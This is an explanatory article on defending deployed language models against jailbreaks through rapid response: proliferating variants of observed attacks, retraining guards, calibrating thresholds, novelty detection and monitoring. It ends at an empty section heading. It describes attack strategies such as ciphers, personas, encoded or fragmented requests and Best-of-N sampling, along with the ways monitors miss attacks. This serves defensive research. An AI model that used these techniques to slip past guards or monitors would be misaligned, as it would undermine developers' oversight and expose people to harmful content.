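# Rapid response to LLM jailbreaks: blocking attack families from a few observed examples

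## What is rapid response, and how does it differ from fixed defences?

Rapid response is a method of defending a deployed large language model (LLM) against jailbreaks, which are inputs or conversations that get a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to prevent. The developer watches for attacks that succeed and uses a few of them to update the defences to block the whole family of similar attacks. The name comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, New York University and the MATS research programme. They also built a benchmark for the method, on which their best technique cut the success rate of known strategies more than 240-fold when given one example of each.

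The usual alternative is a static defence, which developers train before release and leave unchanged while attackers look for ways around it. Such a defence has to withstand attacks that nobody has yet devised. Developers who use rapid response expect some attacks to get through, and try to stop each one from working for long.

### Jailbreaks, guards and two error rates

Most developers' first defence against misuse is safety training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, they train it further to refuse harmful requests, such as a direct request for a nerve agent recipe. A jailbreak gets the model to comply anyway, for example by presenting the request as part of a novel. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) trace this weakness to a tension between the training aims of helpfulness and harmlessness.

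Many developers add a guard, a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs, its outputs or both. If a guard classes a message as a request for weapons instructions, the user sees a stock refusal instead of an answer. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guards, define success against such a system by two conditions that must hold together. For a guard that reads the prompt P before the model gives its response R, they are

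Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R) = true.

The judge is a model or person that reviews the finished exchange and decides whether the response served the harmful goal. A garbled message that gets past the guard but produces no useful response therefore does not count as a jailbreak.

An attack family is a set of jailbreaks that use the same strategy with different wording or for different harmful requests. For example, messages that hide a request in a cipher form one family, whether the request concerns malware or poison, because they all exploit the fact that models are worse at recognising danger in encoded text. Researchers define families differently. *DoubtProbe* (2026) uses much broader groups: manual or conversational attacks, attacks found by optimisation or search, and automated or heavily structured attacks. Whether a defence has blocked a whole family therefore depends on how the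 researcher defined that family.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output, so 20 successes in 100 attempts give an ASR of 20%. Some researchers instead count a harmful goal as reached if any of several attempts succeeds, and Luo and Han warn that such differences make studies hard to compare. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the first method gives 10%, while the second gives about 65% with ten attempts per goal. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests, such as a student's question about why two cleaning products are dangerous together, that the system refuses or blocks. Neither rate means much without the other, because a guard that blocked every message would have an ASR of zero and a benign refusal rate of 100%.

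### The loop

A full round of rapid response has seven steps.

1. Observe a success. A judge, a tester or a user's report brings to light an exchange in which the model produced prohibited content.
2. Identify the strategy. The developer sets aside the topic of the request and works out which weakness the attack exploited.
3. Generate variants. A language model writes many more attacks that use the same strategy for other harmful requests, a technique that Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation.
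4. Update the defence, for instance by retraining the guard on the variants together with harmless messages.
5. Test the update on attacks that it has not seen, and on ordinary requests.
6. Deploy it.
7. Keep watching, since attackers may alter the strategy or find another.

Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a jailbroken answer after the user has received it, but not while the model is writing it. They point out that many services stream text to users as it is generated, and that a thorough review may cost too much or, with human reviewers, take too long. Rapid response depends on this assumption, because a developer who could run the same check live would block the first successful attack. Without a live check, the attack keeps working throughout the exposure window, which runs from its first successful use until an effective update is live.

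Some systems start from published attacks instead of those observed in live traffic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and research papers at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly, and adds what it finds to its reference material. The developer doesn't have to detect successful jailbreaks in live traffic, but the search cannot find attacks that nobody has published.

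### The case against static defences

In November 2024, Peng and colleagues argued for rapid response by pointing to how quickly attackers had beaten published defences. Their example was circuit breaking, introduced that June in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Its developers reasoned that safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves the internal states behind harmful answers within reach of any attack that gets past the refusal, so they trained the model to divert those states. Peng and colleagues write that attackers publicly broke this and many other defences within hours of release. They cite no source for that timing, but by July Schwinn and Geisler (2024) had disputed the method's robustness claims in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

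Defences have a longer record in computer vision. Since about 2013 researchers have known that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to a person, can make a classifier mislabel it. Peng and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking defences against these attacks, who judged that a decade of work and thousands of papers had brought "limited progress". In slides from a talk, Carlini (2022) compared the field with cryptography, where researchers needed less than six years to arrive at a cipher that he called "basically perfect". After a longer time, machine learning researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. Defences do give some protection. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini put a defended classifier's accuracy under attack at usually 50% or 60%, perhaps 70%, and only for the type of attack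 used in its training.

Language models are probably harder to defend than vision models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that vision researchers could agree on a bounded problem, such as an attacker who may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. A jailbreak can be any text, "harmful" has no formal definition, and human experts still find stronger attacks than automated search does. A developer therefore has no reliable way to find the worst attacks and train against them before release.

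Rando and colleagues accept that newer models resist the average attack far better than old ones, but they see barely any improvement in the worst case. Luo and Han's measurements are consistent with this. Three attacks that assign the model a fictional persona reached between 95% and 100% of harmful goals on Vicuna, an older open model, but only 0% or 1% on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests reached more than that on the newer models, and Luo and Han think safety training against well-known personas is the likely cause. The newer models were still vulnerable to an attack that disguises the form of the request, which reached 98% of goals on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, though it had 36 queries per goal and the persona attacks had five.

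Attackers also do not always need a new idea. SecurityWeek reported that a combination of two already public strategies jailbroke xAI's Grok-4 two days after its release on 9 July 2025.

Guards have mostly followed the static pattern too. According to *DARWIN* (2026), widely used ones such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard learn from fixed datasets and do not change after deployment. There are exceptions, among them a guard in commercial use that went through six rounds of updates, which *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) documents. (The word "static" has a second sense in this literature: Wang and colleagues apply it to a guard that inspects a message without altering it, however often its developers retrain it.)

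### Adversarial training and red-teaming

Rapid response uses many of the same methods as older defences and differs mainly in its timing and in where the attacks come from. Safety training teaches a model general habits of refusal before anyone outside has attacked it. Adversarial training is more specific, in that developers collect attacks that work, add them to the training data with the correct responses, and train the model again, often before release. Schwinn and Geisler call adversarial training one of the few reliable methods of the past decade, so the failures of static defences are not evidence against the technique itself. Retraining a guard on observed jailbreaks is similar, but Peng and colleagues take the attacks from the deployed system, where real attackers show the developer what was missing.

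Automated red-teaming and proliferation both use a language model to write attacks. Red-teaming searches for attacks that are new and as diverse as possible, while proliferation copies the strategy of an attack that has already worked. If an attacker has used a cipher to obtain malware, for example, proliferation writes cipher attacks aimed at other harmful requests, whereas red-teaming might find a weakness unrelated to ciphers. Proliferation therefore gives the developer plenty of data about a proven threat but no warning of threats not yet observed. Peng and colleagues suggest combining the two, particularly to defend against altered forms of a known attack.

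### Vassilev's argument that no fixed set of guardrails suffices

Peng and colleagues argued from experience, while Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tried to show that a fixed defence must fail in principle. His article *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, May–June 2026) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

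Vassilev's preprint (2025) models guardrails of every kind as a checker, C(T, p), which returns 1 only if p is a valid proof of the statement T. It assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. The set of prohibited prompts is then infinite, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text.

The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For a prohibited prompt x and a number n, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true of infinitely many prompts. Suppose a program searches through all prohibited prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker confirms T. Writing n into this program takes about log₂ n bits and the rest has a constant length,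 so for a large n the whole program is shorter than n bits. If it output an x, it would contradict T, because a program shorter than n bits would have output x. So for such n the checker can never confirm T, even for prompts where T is true.

From this Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. That conclusion is less well supported than the theorem, because the unprovable statement concerns the length of the programs that output x, and a guard can block x without any information about that length. A guard that refused every message would stop every jailbreak. It would be impractical because it would also refuse benign requests, which Vassilev does not consider. His second version of the theorem covers real systems, whose context windows limit how much text they accept. In one branch of that proof T is false, so the checker's failure to confirm it does not show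 a limitation of the checker. He argues more persuasively, though informally, that people can express the same intent in practically limitless ways, while a guard works from a finite set of rules.

Even if the theorem is accepted, it proves only that bypasses exist. It doesn't provide a way to find one, or the estimates a defender needs of how many there are and how much time or money a search would take. Vassilev's practical advice aims to make a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. In a June 2026 NIST announcement, he recommends using red teams to look for new adversarial prompts before attackers do, continuously updating defences against what they find, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

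Whether updates achieve that has to be measured. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies gave one indication of how much the time needed to break a model can change. His team needed about ten minutes to break one model, using a public attack they already knew, and over seven hours to break another released six months later. They had still broken every model they tried. Because these were two different models, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of updating either one.

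### Why an update is not quite a patch

Security organisations have begun to treat jailbreaks somewhat like software flaws. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a numbered vulnerability note in the format it uses for software. The comparison is useful but limited. If a program crashes whenever someone enters a name too long for the memory set aside for it, a programmer can add a correct length check, and no long name will cause that crash again.

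A guard gives each message a score and blocks those above a threshold. When it misses a jailbreak, there is no single faulty line to correct. Retraining it on the jailbreak and its variants raises their scores above the threshold. An altered attack may still score below the threshold, and harmless messages that resemble the attack may now be blocked.

Peng and colleagues write that their retrained guard improved "instead of just shifting the classification boundary". They mean that it got better at telling attacks from harmless requests, rather than just stricter. It stopped many more attacks while refusing hardly any more harmless requests. But the guard still learned this boundary from examples, so nothing guarantees that it will classify messages unlike them correctly.

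Ordinary software is harder to secure than the example of the long name suggests. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) attributes part of the difficulty of securing machine learning to its statistical nature, which leaves a defender unsure whether odd behaviour comes from an attack or from unfamiliar data. It adds that conventional security engineers also deal with unpredictable bugs and with code too large to interpret easily. The difference is partly one of degree, but a programmer can often confine a fix to one function, whereas retraining a guard can change its decision on any message. Developers therefore need to test each update against old attack families as well as the new one.

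## How does a defender learn that a jailbreak has succeeded?

The live defences missed any jailbreak that succeeded, so the developer needs another way to find it. Peng and colleagues assume that reviewing finished exchanges will reveal such jailbreaks. Developers also hear of jailbreaks from people outside the company, such as researchers who report them for a reward, government testers and customers. Some researchers have tried to automate the search by flagging any input that looks unlike the guard's training data.

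### Reviewing finished exchanges

A later review can catch what a live check misses because the reviewer has the whole answer and more time. When a service streams text, a live check has to assess each part before the rest is written. An answer about a toxic gas may open with what looks like safety advice and give the prohibited quantities ten paragraphs later. A later review can also concentrate on suspicious traffic, so the developer can use a larger model or a human reviewer.

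Anthropic uses both kinds of check. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), meant to stop people from using the model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Guards screen inputs and outputs live, at first only for biological weapons. Offline monitors are classifiers that analyse exchanges afterwards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says the monitors perform better than the guards because they can use more computing and take longer, but they come too late for the company to intervene right away. They show how often attackers get past the guards, how often the guards block legitimate requests, and in some cases which jailbreak an attacker used. The paper gives no detection rate for the monitors, so it is unclear how many jailbreaks they miss.

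The reviewer also has to decide how harmful an answer must be to count as a success. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which testers tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Graders scored each answer by how many key details it contained, using a list drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. On one question, the pass mark was 4, successful jailbreaks averaged 6.0 and the model without safeguards averaged 9.6. Jailbroken answers scored lower than that model's answers on seven of the eight questions, probably in large part because testers moved on once they passed. A judge with a high pass mark will miss answers that leak part of a recipe, but a low pass mark will lead it to flag ordinary chemistry. Live traffic is harder to grade than a challenge because the developer has no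 prepared list of questions and correct details.

Peng and colleagues' benchmark does not test how well a developer can detect successful jailbreaks. They used a single model, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, to label whether each attack had worked, and treated its labels as correct. Their results therefore show how well a defence responds to successes the developer already knows about, not how many successes a developer would find.

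### Reports from outside the company

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic's bounty for ASL-3 offers $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that bypasses safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. The reward rises with the range of questions it works on and the quality of the answers. In the public challenge, 339 testers got past the safeguards on the first question, but only four obtained answers to all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, a pace at which the top reward comes to about $520 an hour.

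A bounty report gives the defender a working example from someone willing to explain it. But the bounty programme pays for universal jailbreaks on a set of test questions, so testers have little reason to report a technique that works only on a narrow topic.

The bounty also lets Anthropic test its monitors, and testing them is one of the aims listed in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The company runs the monitors on the testers' traffic and checks whether they flag people who bypassed the guards. The result carries over to live traffic only if malicious users attack in similar ways. Peng and colleagues similarly expect monitoring in general to give the most timely warning if most people who discover jailbreaks are benevolent and use strategies similar to those of malicious users.

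Government testers bring more specialised knowledge. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how teams from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of Anthropic's guards before and after release. Anthropic gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, internal documents about the safeguards, and direct access to the guards' scores. With the scores, a tester can tell whether a change brings an attack closer to success, while an ordinary user learns only that the system blocked the message.

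The teams found that false claims inside a message could stop the early guards from detecting it, and that coded or fragmented harmful text could also get through. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that technique alone would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

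These tests can reveal a weakness before any attacker uses it, but the testers had access that few attackers have. Their findings prove that an attack is possible but give little evidence of whether anyone is using it. Anthropic treats the bounty and the expert teams as complementary, since the bounty brings in many varied reports and the teams find subtler attacks.

Threat intelligence can uncover attacks that nobody reports to the developer. Anthropic pays contractors to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for leaked API keys, the credentials that programs use to access a model. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its guards, so someone who steals such a customer's key might not need a jailbreak. The contractors can find techniques that people advertise or discuss, but a seller's claim doesn't prove that a technique works.

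Defenders also need to check public claims of jailbreaks. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that a researcher claimed in June 2026 to have broken the model's safety controls. Anthropic replied within days of the launch that the demonstration had not bypassed its safeguards. In the same month, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that this was a bypass but rated it as minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also announced a new programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks and a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

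Customers who build products on a developer's model may notice misuse that the developer would not recognise. For example, a toll-road company would consider instructions for avoiding a toll harmful, but a guard trained to block weapons recipes would let them through. Few customers have staff to search their logs for jailbreaks, which is one reason to automate the search.

### Novelty detection with AdaptiveGuard

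*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025) presents a guard developed with Transurban, a toll-road operator that uses an LLM assistant for customer service. The guard flags inputs that lie far from its training data, a method called novelty detection. Guards learn mostly from harmful requests in plain language, but many jailbreaks disguise the request. In a preliminary test, Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plain harmful requests, but only 12% when the same requests were encoded.

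AdaptiveGuard is a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. Yang and colleagues trained it on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts. All were under 100 characters long, to match the typical length of Transurban customers' questions. For each prompt x the model produces two raw scores, z_safe and z_unsafe, and training has two aims. One is to classify prompts correctly, and the corresponding loss, L_CE, is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The other is to separate ordinary prompts from jailbreaks by a quantity called energy:

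s(x) = −T · log(exp(z_safe/T) + exp(z_unsafe/T)),

where T is a constant that sets the scale. High scores give low energy. With T = 1, for example, scores of 5 and −1 give an energy of about −5.0, while scores of 0.2 and 0.1 give about −0.8. The second loss is

L_OOD = average of max(0, s(x) − m_in)² over ordinary prompts + average of max(0, m_out − s(x′))² over jailbreaks x′.

An ordinary prompt adds to this loss only if its energy is above the limit m_in, and a jailbreak only if its energy is below m_out. Training therefore lowers the energy of ordinary prompts and raises that of jailbreaks. The researchers took the 17,176 jailbreak prompts for this step from a public collection and did not use them for the classification loss. The total loss weights both parts equally: L = 0.5 · L_OOD + 0.5 · L_CE.

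Once trained, AdaptiveGuard detects novelty by distance instead of energy. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers, f(x), by averaging the model's internal values for the prompt's words and word fragments in the second-to-last layer. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance from f(x) to the average of each class c in the training data, μ_c:

d_c(x) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)).

The matrix Σ records how much the training prompts vary in each direction, so the distance measures how unusual a gap is as well as how large. If training prompts typically vary by 10 units in one direction and, independently, by 1 unit in another, a gap of 10 units counts as 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second.

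The guard measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the safe and unsafe averages, and flags the prompt as novel if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training distances. They also tried detecting novelty using energy, a likelihood ratio and the disagreement between several predictions, but the Mahalanobis distance gave the best balance of errors.

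The test set had 1,050 jailbreaks, made with ten strategies, and 954 ordinary prompts. AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks (its recall), and 96.8% of its flags were correct (its precision). The test is somewhat easier than the word "novel" suggests, because the detector had already trained on thousands of jailbreaks, some of which may have used the same strategies.

Each flag triggers an update by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of retraining that takes little compute and leaves the original parameters fixed. LoRA adds a product BA to a weight matrix W and trains only B and A, which are much smaller than W. A 768 × 768 matrix W contains 589,824 numbers, while B and A together contain 49,152 at the rank of 32 that Yang and colleagues chose.

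To measure how fast the guard learned, the researchers gave it jailbreaks of one strategy, one at a time, and tested it on 50 held-out jailbreaks after each update. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance, with a range of 2 to 38, while Llama Guard needed a median of four. Both learned more slowly from requests in encoded text or in Zulu. An update took 0.6 seconds, so the exposure window would depend far more on the time needed to find and check jailbreaks and test the updated guard than on training time.

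The updates barely changed AdaptiveGuard's performance on the 954 ordinary prompts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 85% and varied by no more than 0.4%. When the researchers retrained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the score was 80%. They also updated a single guard on all ten strategies in turn, and it blocked every held-out jailbreak. They conclude that it remembers earlier attacks, but the evidence is weak because they tested each strategy just after the guard had trained on it. The result does not show whether the guard still blocked the first strategy after learning the tenth.

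### Why most flags would be false

A precision of 96.8% would not carry over to live traffic, because more than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. The false positive rate, the share of ordinary prompts that the detector flags, is a better guide. A recall of 95.5% on 1,050 jailbreaks means about 1,003 correct flags, and at the stated precision there must have been about 33 false ones. Out of 954 ordinary prompts, that is a false positive rate of about 3.5%. (Yang and colleagues elsewhere give the number of detected jailbreaks as 992, which would lower the recall to 94.5% but hardly changes the false positive rate.)

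Suppose that one input in 10,000 is a jailbreak. A million inputs then include 100 jailbreaks, of which the detector flags about 96. It also flags 3.5% of the other 999,900, or about 35,000 ordinary messages. Only about 0.3% of the flags are real. In general, if p is the share of jailbreaks in the traffic, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

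At this base rate, half of the flags would be correct only if the false positive rate f were about 0.01%, less than 1/300 of its value in the test.

The rate could be higher or lower in a real service. About two thirds of the ordinary test prompts were harmful requests in plain language, whereas most real users make harmless requests. The guard also trained only on short prompts, so it might treat a long but harmless message, such as a pasted contract, as highly unusual.

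False flags also affect the updates. In the experiments, Yang and colleagues updated the guard only on jailbreaks it had correctly flagged. In a live service with the same error rate, tens of thousands of ordinary messages per million would trigger updates too. If the system labelled them as attacks, the guard would learn to block harmless messages, so someone has to sort the flagged messages first.

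A judge can do part of the sorting. AdaptiveGuard inspects only the prompt, so a flag means that a message is unusual, not that an attack succeeded. The judge has to examine the response to determine whether the attack succeeded. Suppose all 96 flagged jailbreaks succeeded, and the judge recognises 90% of them and clears 99% of the false flags. About 86 successful jailbreaks and 350 false flags would remain, so roughly one in five flags would be real, and a human team could review them all.

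Clustering, or grouping similar messages, reduces the work further. If the original 35,000 flags fell into 500 groups, a reviewer who read three messages from each would read only 1,500. Clustering works best when attackers repeat themselves. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Hundreds of variations form a conspicuous group, even though a single one might not attract attention. But a jailbreak that a careful attacker uses only once may end up in a group of harmless messages, where a reviewer who samples three could easily miss it.

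Human reviewers are still useful after the automated steps. They confirm real misuse and clear false positives, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. They can also identify the weakness an attack exploits, which the developer needs to know before generating variants of the attack.

### Attacks that go unnoticed

A monitor can miss the same attack as the guard. If developers train both on similar examples, an encoding that defeats one may also defeat the other. Human reviewers may not catch the attack either. Under its retention policy for business customers, Anthropic lets staff read conversations only in limited cases, such as after an automated flag. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means that reviewers are unlikely to see an exchange that the classifiers passed.

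A guard is supposed to stop harmful requests in ordinary language by classifying them as unsafe, not by detecting them as novel. AdaptiveGuard's test set included 640 such requests as ordinary prompts, so flagging any of them as novel counted as an error. Classifying prompts correctly is harder when each question looks harmless and only the combined answers are dangerous. Anthropic considered this possibility in its 2025 safeguards report and judged it unlikely, because it had designed its guards to block attempts to get harmful help through benign queries. That design goal is weaker evidence than a test of whether the guards meet it.

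If the discoverer of a jailbreak keeps it secret, defenders won't learn of it from bounty reports or forums. Anthropic thinks this threat is unlikely because an attacker would have to find the technique well before the many bounty hunters, red teams and hobbyists who are also looking. A seller would also need buyers who wouldn't report it to Anthropic for the reward, and those buyers would risk detection on the black market.

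The argument is reasonable for techniques that many people are likely to discover. It is less convincing when a group has its own experts or can pay more than the bounty. Anthropic acknowledges that the programme may become less effective if universal jailbreaks are worth more than the bounty. If a jailbreak is kept secret, the developer has to rely mainly on its own monitoring to detect it.

Monitoring depends on stored data because some misuse is visible only across many exchanges. One account might ask about equipment and another about materials, with nothing suspicious in either conversation. OpenAI does not keep the prompts and answers of some business customers. According to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing safety systems for these customers assess each interaction separately, so they cannot link repeated attempts to probe the safeguards or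 detect coordination between accounts.

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of exchanges with its most capable models, even for organisations that had previously used its models with no retention. Thirty days may still be too short to reveal a slow project, since in 2025 Anthropic expected that someone building a weapon with a model's help would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Anthropic keeps flagged material for longer, but that helps only if an early exchange is flagged.

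Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention. Anthropic is therefore developing a system that lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitors analyse the data and send their flags to the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention. OpenAI is testing a similar system, from which it would receive only the category and severity of an alert. Both systems could reveal misuse spread over many sessions, but the developer might never obtain the text of the jailbreak. Rapid response needs at least one example, so the developer would depend on the customer being willing to share one.

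## How are a few examples turned into a working block?

A developer who has a copy of a successful jailbreak can block that exact text with one line of code, but this achieves little because an attacker can change a few words or use the same strategy to ask for something else. To block the whole family, Peng and colleagues use jailbreak proliferation to generate variants, then compare five ways of building a defence from them.

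### Jailbreak proliferation

For each variant, Peng and colleagues give a language model an observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new attack that applies it to the new request. They use Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and make 1,000 attempts for each strategy, spread evenly over different harmful requests. Each attempt starts from a single observed jailbreak, because they assume the defender cannot tell which examples belong to the same family. If the observed attack took several messages, the model writes a whole conversation. If the original is too long for the model, the program drops its earliest turns until it fits. This may remove important parts of a gradual attack, whose early turns lead up to the harmful request.

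Many variants are faulty. In one case the model had to write an encoded request for help hacking into a secure network, but the decoded message is a muddled question about how to ensure secure access to the network. In another, the model had to ask for instructions for a bomb made from household items, but instead asked how to make a device that would warn a community of an emergency. Both variants keep the form of the attack but lose the harmful request. The topic can also drift from one harm to another, which matters less because the message is still harmful. A variant that Peng and colleagues present as faithful was supposed to concern identity theft, but the requests hidden in it are about suicide.

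A variant that has lost its harmful request is a mislabelled example, and it trains the guard to treat the form of the message as dangerous in itself. Six strategies with 1,000 attempts each make 6,000 variants, and the training set contained about 6,000 attacks, so Peng and colleagues seem to have kept most of the faulty ones. A developer could have a judge check each variant before training, which would take more time and computation.

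Accurate variants can cause the same problem if the harmless training examples look nothing like them. Peng and colleagues took their harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of user queries to ChatGPT, after automated filters had removed inappropriate content. Probably very few of these prompts are in cipher, so a guard trained on them could end up treating all encoded text as an attack and blocking a student who wants help with a cipher puzzle.

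One remedy is to add harmless examples in the same form as the attacks, as the developers of the commercial guard in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* do. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), 74 open-source language models wrote the training data in pairs, each with a risky example and a harmless one that has similar surface features. Such data do not always solve the problem. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports six rounds of added data and one change to the training objective. When the guard caught more disguised harmful requests, it repeatedly blocked more disguised harmless ones too, and changes that reduced the overblocking let more harmful requests through.

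The choice of harmless examples can also determine whether the guard keeps what it has learned. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote harmful requests at three levels of bluntness and fine-tuned a guard, Qwen3Guard, on all three. The guard then caught 98% of the requests that the protected model would have answered, up from 24%. Training on the same data without the rewordings raised the catch rate only to 42%. The retrained guard also blocked more harmless text. Karne then added harmless requests worded at the same three levels, which removed the false positives on indirect phrasing. But training on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, taken from a benchmark of excessive refusals, undid all of the guard's gains on other test sets.

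### Guard Fine-tuning

In Guard Fine-tuning, the strongest of the five methods in the benchmark, the developer retrains the guard on the attacks and the harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters and which they placed in front of the target model to screen its inputs. For most target models the figures were

- 6 strategies × 1,000 attempts ≈ 6,000 attacks
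- 6,000 attacks + 6,000 harmless prompts = 12,000 examples
- 12,000 examples ÷ 32 per step = 375 training steps.

At each step, the program compares the guard's verdicts on 32 examples with the correct labels and adjusts the guard to reduce its errors. Training lasts one epoch, or one pass through the data. One of the six strategies never worked on GPT-4o, so the set for that model had only about 5,000 attacks, and training took about 313 steps. In the hardest version of the test, the defender has seen one jailbreak per strategy, so the thousands of examples come from only six real attacks.

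Like Yang and colleagues with AdaptiveGuard, Peng and colleagues retrained the guard with LoRA, which learns a small correction to the original weights. They chose a rank of eight, so the correction to each matrix can change the guard's internal values along only eight directions. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *LoRA*, on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task needs changes in only a few directions. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a rank-one correction to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million numbers. A rank-eight correction to every weight matrix would have about 24 million, or 0.3% of the model's size.

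The correction starts at zero, so the guard is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can add the correction to the original weights, and the guard runs as fast as before. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the correction restores the original model. The developer can therefore quickly undo an update that starts to block paying customers.

Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full retraining on small and medium datasets. It did worse when the dataset exceeded the correction's capacity, and in some cases when each step used many examples. A set of 12,000 examples in batches of 32 probably avoids both problems, although Thinking Machines tested LoRA on instruction following and reasoning, not on guards.

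The updated guard can combine clues from a message's wording, structure and apparent purpose, so it may recognise the strategy in new wording, with new requests and in some altered forms. The new data does not help it detect attacks that exploit an entirely different weakness. It also cannot classify text by content if it cannot decode the text, and at best learns that the encoding is suspicious. Very long attacks are also a problem, because Llama Guard 2 can take in only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Peng and colleagues cut the middle out of anything longer.

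What a model learns from each attack is spread over millions of numbers, so a developer cannot find and delete the part that came from one attack. To remove it, the developer has to train the model again without that attack's examples.

### Setting the threshold

To score a message with Llama Guard, the developer takes the probability of the first token in its answer and converts it into a probability that the message is unsafe, according to documentation ctdfuji quotes in the forum thread *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*. The developer then chooses a cut-off. Retraining changes the scores of all messages, including harmless ones, so the old cut-off may then be too strict or too lenient.

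Peng and colleagues choose a new cut-off that keeps the refusal rate at its level before the update. Let s_old(x) and s_new(x) be the scores of a prompt x before and after retraining, and let H be a set of N harmless prompts. For a cut-off τ, the refusal rate is

R(s, τ) = (number of prompts x in H with s(x) ≥ τ) / N.

The developer chooses τ_new so that

R(s_new, τ_new) = R(s_old, τ_old).

Peng and colleagues apply this to the whole system, including the target model's own refusals. The target model does not change, so they only have to adjust the guard's cut-off.

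Suppose the old guard blocked 60 of 6,000 harmless prompts, or 1%, and 400 of 1,000 attacks. After retraining, the developer ranks the harmless prompts by their new scores and sets the cut-off at the 60th highest, so the guard still blocks 60 of them. If it now blocks 900 of the attacks, it has become better at telling attacks from harmless prompts. The developer could also have blocked 900 attacks by lowering the old guard's cut-off, but that would have blocked more harmless prompts too, perhaps 900 instead of 60.

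The difference is easy to miss when a developer adds a second detector. Karne set several monitors, including four guards, to each flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The best single monitor let through 153 of 344 harmful requests that the target model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. The best pair let through 108, but it flagged 1.8% of the harmless prompts. When Karne allowed the best single monitor to flag 1.8% as well, it let through 116. Greater strictness alone could therefore account for 37 of the 45 additional requests that the pair caught.

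The calibrated refusal rate applies only to messages like those in H, but Peng and colleagues calibrated on the training set. The guard had already learned that those prompts were harmless, so it probably scored them lower than it would score new harmless messages. A cut-off that gives a 1% refusal rate on the training set could therefore give a higher rate in use. They acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat before the update, so part of its low refusal rate afterwards came from fitting it to that collection.

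Other researchers have found that these rates transfer poorly. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set several detectors to block 1% of 805 general instructions, but they blocked different shares of other harmless texts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports a more extreme case in screening model responses, where the guard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless responses in one test set and 56.3% in another. A developer would do better to calibrate on the service's own recent harmless traffic, kept out of the training data.

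### Regex

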